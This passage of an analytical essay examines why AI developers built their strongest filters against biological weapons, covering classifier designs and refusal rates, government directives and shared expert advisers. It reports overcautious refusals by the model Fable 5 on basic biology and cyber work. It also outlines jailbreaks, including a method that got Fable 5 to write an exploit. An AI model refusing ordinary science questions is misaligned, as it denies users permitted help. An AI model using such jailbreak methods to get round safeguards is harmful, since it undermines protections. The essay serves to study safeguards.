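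Sharma and colleagues then built a better version for chemical weapons alone. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. When they applied the improved method to the wider CBRN rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The two refusal figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the same technique produces more false positives when it covers more subjects.

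*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the request that led to it. To save computing power, a probe (a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity) screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. Anthropic tested this system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

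The table compares four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
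| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The cost figures are relative to the older classifiers, not to the main model. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest design would add less than 1%. The new design accounts for less of the fall in refusals since 2025 than it seems to, because Anthropic's updated version of the old design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

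The evidence on security is more limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest design and found one serious flaw, so the estimated rate of five per million is very uncertain. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the third design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

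By early 2026, Anthropic could filter weapons-related requests while refusing few harmless ones on average, but scientists are wrongly refused more often than the average Claude user. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If one request in 1,000 came from a working virologist and every refusal fell on that group, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would block half of the virologists' requests.

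### Why a long project is easier to obstruct

A filter can hinder a weapons project without catching every request. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if its answers are reliable, detailed and available for most of the questions that come up. Reliability matters because a non-expert usually can't tell a correct scientific answer from a wrong one.

Sharma and colleagues' most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten test questions. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer and a project fails without all of them. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For 20 answers, it is about 0.004%. Sharma and colleagues use a somewhat richer model that also counts partial answers. They conclude that the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects, though they describe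 this as an illustration.

The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next. It also leaves out retries and other sources, such as textbooks or a rival company's model. A universal jailbreak would defeat the argument, which is why Anthropic pays so much for reports of one.

Hacking projects can have many steps too, but a hacker can run a piece of code and see immediately whether it works, so a wrong or incomplete answer sets a hacker back less than it does a novice in a laboratory. A single exploit may also be valuable by itself. Filters suit biology better in this respect, although the largest cyberattacks, such as a coordinated attack on a power grid, are also long projects.

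### Harmless blocks for each harmful one

How much a filter inconveniences users depends heavily on how many of them have legitimate questions about its subject. Suppose ten in every million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks nine of them but also wrongly blocks one in ten of the harmless requests on its subject. The table shows the results for a narrow subject that accounts for 0.5% of all requests and a broad one that accounts for 10%.

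| Per million requests | Narrow subject | Broad subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests on the subject | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| False-positive rate across all requests | 0.05% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless blocks for each harmful one | 56 | 1,111 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but on the broad subject it blocks 20 times as many harmless requests for each harmful one. If few people ask about weapons-relevant biology and a great many ask about software, a strict filter is practical for biology but not for software.

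However, this assumes that harmful requests are equally common in both subjects. The true rates probably differ a great deal, because cybercrime happens every day and biological terrorism is extremely rare. If the broad subject had 20 times as many harmful requests, the classifier would block 180 of them, and the ratio would fall back to 56 mistakes for each harmful request blocked. The broad filter would still inconvenience 20 times as many legitimate users, but it would also stop 20 times as many attackers. A developer could reply that 56 mistakes are easier to justify for obstructing a pandemic than for obstructing a theft. This is the argument from expected harm again, which doesn't depend on how well filters work.

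### Four categories of hacking request

According to HLTH (2026), Anthropic published its rules for filtering hacking requests after restoring access to Claude Fable 5, which it had suspended under US export controls that ended on 30 June. Its classifiers sort these requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
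| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

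Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. These fall into what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company would rather allow them, but blocks them to be more confident of catching similar requests that are dangerous. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The biology classifier also has a safety margin, but even after narrowing the filter in August, Anthropic aims to block dual-use biology requests as well as harmful ones, while in cybersecurity it aims to allow some dual-use work. Its reason is that defenders have to find flaws in order to fix them, and the security profession has long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The company also judges a search for flaws partly by what rival models can do, and prefers to let Fable find a flaw if many of them could find it too.

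These rules fit the argument that biology suits filters better, but the difference in practice is small. Many penetration testers and exploit developers do legitimate work, and Fable 5 is meant to block them anyway. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in October that its generally available models "block most cyber work".

According to Anthropic, its biology filter is more precise than its cyber filter. As of September 2026, the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the subjects with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic is confident enough in the filter to charge users for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, while it doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked at the same point.

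But the comparison depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something outside the classifier's intended scope, and in biology that scope includes dual-use research. When Fable 5 refuses a vaccine researcher's question about virology, the classifier has worked as intended, so the refusal isn't counted as a false positive. The rate in biology would be higher, perhaps much higher, if it included every harmless request the classifier blocks.

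### Fable 5 as a test of the argument

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a near-total block on biology, even though the filter had become disruptive to users. It should have hesitated if its main reason for filtering biology was that doing so disrupted users little.

Reporters and users soon found that this covered basic biology. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), describes tests by the technology site The Verge in which Fable 5 declined to explain cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever and how mRNA vaccines work. The older Opus 4.8 took over these questions and could nearly always answer them in full. Fable 5 was noticeably less restrictive about chemistry and hacking. For example, it described the explosive TNT but left out how to make it.

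In a small, unsigned test by seconds0, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam for AI models. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the false positives were concentrated in a few sciences.

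Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported customer complaints the day after the launch. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The same article noted that a model sold as a leading tool for science couldn't explain what prions are (the infectious proteins that cause mad cow disease) without handing the question to a weaker model.

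At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, a 5% rate would interrupt about 5,000 sessions for each harmful one, a worse ratio than for the broad subject in the worked example. The figure for biology alone would be lower, because the 5% is an upper limit that also covers hacking and other subjects.

Anthropic justified the block by citing the damage that misuse of biology could do, not the filter's low cost. This is fairly good evidence that biology came first for some reason other than its suitability for filtering.

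A defender of the explanation could answer that Anthropic was able to block a whole science only because so few sessions involve it. Anthropic could not have blocked almost all programming, they could argue, because programming is one of the main things people use Claude for. This reply has some force. It suggests that the narrowness of biology affects how much a developer can block, even if it doesn't determine which danger the developer worries about.

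#### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to achieve August's 85% cut in biology fallbacks. The company described permitted uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and produced new training examples.

Most of the benefit went to people who weren't doing research. Fable 5 became better at interpreting laboratory results, discussing symptoms and teaching biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

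The revision showed that Anthropic could make the filter much narrower, measured by the number of requests, but it may have changed very little for a working virologist. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a scientist's question can fall back because of a document rather than the question itself.

How much a user loses from a fallback depends on how good the substitute model is. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks where the classifiers triggered, so blocked users still got an answer but lost Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. Later results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that the loss can be small. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. This is probably weak evidence about virology,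 because a general test may include few tasks that the filter is designed to stop.

On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. If the less capable model is nearly as good, a scientist who is moved to it loses little, but so does an attacker, unless that model has strong filters too.

### Whether biology is still a narrow subject

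The argument was more convincing when chatbots were of little use to professional biologists, because filters then inconvenienced few of them. Anthropic has since tried to make its models more useful for research. In June 2026 it released Claude Science, an app with more than 60 ready-made tools and connections to research software, some of them for genomics (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists*, 2026). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could make some parts of drug design ten times faster.

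Drug design is also one of the subjects on which Fable 5 often falls back. Anthropic promoted the model for this work but advises people on its help page not to use it for that purpose. The claims about drug design may apply to the version with looser safeguards, which would explain the discrepancy, but they still show that Anthropic expects many legitimate users in the area it filters most strictly.

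As Claude's abilities have grown, Anthropic has widened the part of biology it considers dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic focused on the worst misuses, but by August 2026 its filter covered whole research fields. The company explained that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so help that was once harmless might now give an attacker a real advantage. If models keep improving, both the number of scientists who want help and the range of requests that worry Anthropic are likely to grow.

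In the worked example, if use by scientists raised the narrow subject's share of requests from 0.5% to 5% and the number of harmful requests stayed the same, the same classifier would block about 560 harmless requests for each harmful one instead of 56. Better classifiers could offset some of this, as they did in August, but they can't remove the problem completely because some dual-use requests look the same whoever sends them.

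Weapons-relevant work may still be a small part of biology. Most biologists don't work with dangerous pathogens, and a classifier that blocked only the few steps that matter for a weapon would affect almost no one else. Anthropic hasn't yet built one it trusts to do this for its most capable models.

Filtering is also less closely tied to biology than the argument implies. Anthropic now uses classifiers to stop rivals from distilling Fable, which means training their own models on its answers, and to block a few kinds of work on developing large language models. Both subjects are among those with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic's prototype had a refusal rate of 44%, which would have looked unsuitable for any subject, so biology may look unusually suitable for filtering partly because Anthropic worked on it first.

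### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic's answer to the scientists it blocks is trusted access, which it already offered on a small scale in 2025. Anthropic said at the time that its staff considered whether an applicant's organisation was legitimate, followed company policy and kept its information secure.

Anthropic introduced the filter for its newest models before the checks. In June 2026 it said that approved biology researchers would be able to use Mythos 5. On 27 August it announced free credits for academic laboratories, worth up to $50,000 a project, but said biologists and chemists were still limited to its less capable Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government.

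In September the programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, was open by invitation to selected US organisations, according to R&D World. By November researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, but their organisations still had to pass Anthropic's checks. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which some drug companies may find hard to accept for confidential research. It offers security professionals a similar scheme with three levels of access.

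Trusted access makes a strict public filter easier to justify, because the people who lose most from the filter have another way to get help. It works best when those people are few and belong to institutions that a company can check. Biology fits these conditions fairly well, since research on dangerous pathogens mostly takes place in established laboratories, whereas many cybersecurity researchers work alone. A scientist at a small laboratory outside the United States may still wait much longer for access than one at a large American company.

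Vetting also fails if an attacker can pass as a legitimate scientist. The US Army laboratory that employed Bruce Ivins, the anthrax suspect, would probably have met Anthropic's criteria. A developer that opens its strongest biological model to such institutions gives up some protection against insiders and must rely more on monitoring how they use it.

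## The case that governments set the order

Developers may also build their strongest safeguards against whatever security officials ask them about. Officials have classified knowledge that companies lack, including intelligence on who is trying to make weapons, and they can regulate a company that ignores them. Governments had worried about biological weapons for decades, so on this explanation AI companies adopted an existing official priority.

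When Anthropic explained its focus on biology in September 2025, it wrote that governments have special knowledge of possible attackers' plans and intentions, and that it had "benefited immensely" from working with the US and UK AI institutes. This shows that officials helped with the work, but not that they set the order. If they did, their requests should have come before the companies' choices, and safeguards should have changed when the requests changed.

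### Which came first

Anthropic began testing its models on biology around the start of 2023 and put biological weapons first in its policy that September. That December, OpenAI singled out biology and chemistry in its first framework. The table compares those choices with the main government measures.

| Measure | Date | Misuse covered | Before or after the companies chose biology |
|---|---|---|---|
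| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity | After Anthropic's first tests, before either company's policy |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | CBRN weapons, especially biological; hacking | After Anthropic's policy, before OpenAI's |
| Testing agreements with the US institute | August 2024 | National security risks | After both |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation | After both |
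| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | National security risks, including biological ones and hacking | After both |
| Nuclear classifier | August 2025 | Nuclear weapons | After both |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | CBRN weapons; hacking by a model acting alone | After both |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Hacking | After both |

Only the first two could have influenced the original choice, and the second came too late for Anthropic. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, treated biology as a special case. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies also had to report the results of any tests of their models related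 to biological weapons, but the order did not require the same for chemical or nuclear weapons. A separate section on CBRN threats called for "a particular focus on biological weapons".

The order put fairly weak pressure on companies, because they had to report the tests they had done but didn't have to do any, and it set no standard for safeguards. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Anthropic activated its strictest biological safeguards four months later, and OpenAI followed two months after that. If the order had been their main reason for guarding against biological weapons, they should have been relaxing their safeguards by then.

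Some official interest in biology survived the change of president, however. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The agreements were to give the institute's parent agency access to major new models before and after release, but they didn't make the results public or cover every leading developer (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Trump administration kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A House Science Committee briefing (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks CAISI is supposed to evaluate.

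The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks. The plan mostly lists tasks for government agencies rather than companies. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, notes that the plan includes cyberattacks among the possible dangers. The plan also called for screening orders for synthetic DNA.

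Outside experts had asked for much of this. In March the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) urged the administration to have the institute develop biosecurity tests for AI models and to keep the existing DNA screening framework. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also asked for stronger screening. So even where officials asked for work on biology, some of the demand had started outside government.

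### The nuclear classifier

The strongest evidence that official expertise can produce a safeguard comes from the nuclear case. Anthropic can't easily judge which answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant information is secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings.

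After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tried it on hundreds of artificial prompts, since the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations. The NNSA checked the results, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

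The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas in real use almost none are. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3%. In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that analyses several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

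Anthropic could not have built its nuclear classifier in the same way without the government. But if official expertise had set the order, nuclear weapons should have come first, because that is the area where officials know the most that companies don't. Instead, Anthropic announced the classifier about three months after its strictest biological safeguards, as an experiment on part of its traffic. OpenAI cites secrecy as one reason it can't fully study nuclear risks. Classified knowledge can therefore hold a safeguard back unless an agency is willing to help, as the NNSA did.

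### Laws that cover more than weapons

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who uses a model as a hacking assistant therefore seems to fall outside the definition, and the law doesn't mention manipulation.

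Like SB 53, Anthropic's policy treats hacking differently from weapons, but the company can't have copied the law. It had already reduced hacking to an "ongoing assessment" by May 2025, four months before the law passed. Lawmakers acknowledged in the text that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and they left each company to set its own thresholds. Anthropic wrote its current thresholds after the law passed, and they leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, although SB 53 covers both.

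The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a broader list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so the Code covers the hacking assistant that SB 53 seems to miss.

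OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet the baseline requirements in California and the EU, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The Governance Framework's definitions of CBRN and cyber risk repeat the EU Code almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control also borrows from SB 53, covering anything a model does by itself that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

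The list of risks came from the laws, but OpenAI set the danger levels itself. The middle CBRN tier in the new document is the High threshold that OpenAI had adopted in April 2025. OpenAI also continued to put biological tests first.

Safeguards against hacking grew after the EU Code appeared, but that is weak evidence of the law's influence. OpenAI had tracked hacking since 2023, and its own rules already required safeguards once a model reached the level it calls High.

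Manipulation is a better test, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months before the Code was published. OpenAI covered the subject again in a document because of the law, but without the risk tiers used for the other three categories. Other companies also seem unsure how to assess it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatory companies was still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting.

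Google DeepMind did more. Its framework, revised two months after the Code, includes a threshold for manipulation. Yet in tests by Kowal and colleagues, the company's Gemini 3 Pro still accepted nearly every request to argue for extreme positions. So far, the law has more clearly affected what companies write about manipulation than what their models refuse to do.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

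In June 2026 the US government, concerned about hacking, showed that it could force a change in safeguards within weeks. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and President Trump signed an order in response on 2 June.

Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention biology, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a licensing requirement.

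Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June, the government sent the company an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

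The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic learned that it came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

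Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reason for it. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Its later tests supported the claim that Fable 5 had added little. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts had made the same argument.

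The administration presented the ban as temporary. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hope was for Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

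The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) said the company had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

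According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of the original safeguards than the ban implied. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was making "almost vibes-based" decisions, PYMNTS reported. His criticism is somewhat partisan, but it is evidence that officials don't always know more than the companies they direct.

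Other developers had reason to pay attention. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. The company received approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that approval is now voluntary in name only. The think tank criticizes the administration, but people across the political spectrum have reached the same conclusion.

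This is the best evidence that government pressure can change a safeguard, but the pressure was all about hacking. Neither the June order nor the Amazon report concerned biology, and Fable 5 was already blocking almost every biology question when the directive arrived. In late August, after Anthropic had narrowed the biology filter, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported that the company still withheld protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model. No public order required this. Officials may have asked for it privately, and they were helping Anthropic set up its access programme for biologists, so the public record can't rule out some government influence.

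The episode didn't change Anthropic's formal priorities either, since its scaling policy still has no cyber threshold. Government pressure seems to have affected what Anthropic built more than which dangers it committed to tracking.

### Influence in both directions

Companies also helped decide what officials worried about. Amodei warned senators about biological weapons three months before Biden's order gave those weapons special attention. The timing suggests some influence but doesn't prove it, because officials had much older reasons for concern. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to consult private AI laboratories about which models might pose CBRN risks, so the firms that would have to follow any new rules were among the experts advising on them.

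The same thing happened with hacking in 2026. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos started the process that led to the June order, and the company says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed their approach. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market. Evidently, a company can help make officials afraid of a risk and still have little control over how they respond.

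The exchange between companies and governments could keep biology near the top even if governments didn't put it there. Companies test for biological weapons and report worrying results, officials respond by asking for more tests, and those requests give companies a reason to continue. If nobody has tested for a danger, such as large-scale manipulation, there are no results for officials to respond to. Hacking drew official attention in 2026 because the models' abilities became hard to ignore, which suggests that officials tend to follow evidence from the companies rather than prompt it.

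### Defence and intelligence customers

Companies might also put security officials' concerns first because they want the government as a customer. Axios reported in November 2024 that AI developers were racing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just joined the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. For the nuclear tests, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is part of the Energy Department, as is the NNSA, later expanded its use of Claude, according to Anthropic.

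These links show that testing and sales sometimes involved the same agencies, but not that any customer asked for biological safeguards. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against a simple commercial motive. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has been trying since February 2026 to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after the two disagreed over the terms for using Claude on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its broadest biology filter so far during the dispute, so the filter is unlikely to have been mainly a way to please the Pentagon.

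## The case that shared advisers and industry forums set the order

AI companies may also all prioritize biological weapons because they consult the same specialists. Few people work on AI and biological weapons, and they advise several developers, write the tests those developers use and attend the same workshops. If the companies had consulted experts on fraud or propaganda instead, their strongest safeguards might now cover those subjects.

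Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives this explanation some direct support. Anthropic said it developed its views on known chemical and biological weapons by consulting experts, including some from SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte. It also drew on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, for its threat models (accounts of how an attack might happen). But this passage explains only why Anthropic puts biological weapons ahead of chemical ones. It doesn't say that the same experts compared these weapons with hacking or manipulation.

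### Who advises whom

Anthropic and OpenAI both name outside organisations that worked on their biological tests. The table compares Anthropic's report with OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI first activated its High-level biological safeguards for that product's launch in July 2025.

| Organisation | Role at Anthropic | Role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Advice on the threat model; virology benchmark; help with longer virology tasks | 350 virology questions; outside assessment; red-teaming |
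| Signature Science | Help with longer virology tasks | Scenarios testing help with novel weapons, and ratings of the results |
| FutureHouse | Four sets of questions on laboratory research | One of the same sets, rewritten |
| Deloitte | Advice on the threat model; help with longer virology tasks; red-teaming; grading | None listed |
| Gryphon Scientific | None listed | Questions and grading rules; a test of hands-on knowledge |

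Anthropic and OpenAI share three of the five organisations, and both use a test from one of them, FutureHouse's ProtocolQA, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Anthropic uses it as a multiple-choice test, while OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to require written answers.

Deloitte advised Anthropic on the threat, helped write tests, spent three days red-teaming a model and graded the attack plans that volunteers wrote in a controlled trial. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but if Deloitte's experts were wrong about how an attack would work, the same mistake could affect the threat model, the tests and the grades. Advisers don't always confirm a client's fears, though. Signature Science's experts rated none of their sessions with ChatGPT agent as a Critical risk.

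OpenAI relied less on outsiders to test the same model's hacking ability. It used more than 100 publicly available security challenges, and its own cybersecurity expert judged how much skill each one needed. It also brought in outside security firms, but to test whether attackers could hijack the model by hiding instructions in material it reads. A software company employs people who understand hacking but probably few who have handled dangerous viruses in a lab, so outside advisers may have more influence in biology.

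Less is known about who advises Google DeepMind on biology. Its clearest link to this network is through the Forum, which Google helped found.

### What the Frontier Model Forum works on

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Its biology group aims to develop shared threat models, tests and safeguards, along with common approaches to thresholds, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. The Forum has similar groups for cybersecurity and nuclear risks but lists none for manipulation.

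The Frontier Model Forum's publications have favoured biology. Its *Publications* page lists 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates up to July 2026. Judging by their titles, five are specifically about biology, two about cybersecurity and one about nuclear security. Another covers both CBRN weapons and hacking, and none is about manipulation. Google DeepMind says it takes feedback from the Forum on its manipulation research, so members evidently discuss the subject to some extent.

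The biology papers cover tests, reporting, thresholds and safeguards. The newest, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), considers what might happen when general-purpose agents operate specialised biological software, a combination that could be more dangerous than either alone. The Forum's first cybersecurity paper, in November 2024, was about defence. Its report on hacking thresholds came out in February 2026, nine months after the equivalent paper on biology. The Forum withholds some sensitive work on both subjects, so the number of published papers may not reflect how much it does on each.

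Forum members agree less about safeguards than the shared papers might suggest. In its 2025 survey of biological safeguards, the Forum found that every member's framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. Only some mentioned custom-trained classifiers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. An industry consensus therefore can't explain why Anthropic built these classifiers, its strongest filter.

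More recently the Forum has put more work into the risk of hacking. In June 2026 its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee that it dealt with large-scale risks, "including and especially" those from advanced cyber capabilities. The subcommittee is responsible for cybersecurity, which may explain the emphasis. The Forum has since published a method for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is still refining. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Such ratings might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was. Amazon and Anthropic both support the new method.

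### Who pays for the work

The AI companies pay for part of this research themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and Nemesys Insights' set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Two of the founding members, Anthropic and OpenAI, now use SecureBio's virology questions to evaluate their own models.

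The Forum also joined Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, to fund a large laboratory trial comparing novices who had an AI model with novices who had only the internet. Anthropic was a co-sponsor. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts had to review the results before the researchers could publish them.

The fund's later grants were more evenly divided. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total. Judging by the titles and the organisations, about four are on biology and three on hacking. The fund had also invited proposals on synthetic content, but none of the winning titles mentions that or persuasion. Nemesys received a grant for an "ICS" benchmark, probably meaning the industrial control systems that run factories and power plants.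 If so, a contractor that had written biological tests could move into cybersecurity when there was money for it.

Philanthropists also support the advisers directly. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general costs and also lists $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which uses genetic sequencing to watch for pandemics. OpenAI has given money to NTI. Scientific American reported that OpenAI chose NTI and 13 other organisations from more than 400 applicants, and that the grant would help experts in different countries share information about AI-related biological threats.

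These grants helped build a field with permanent staff and finished tests. A company can draw on such a field far more easily than on one where it has to start from nothing. None of the grants is evidence that a donor asked a developer to put biology first.

### How a shared priority could sustain itself

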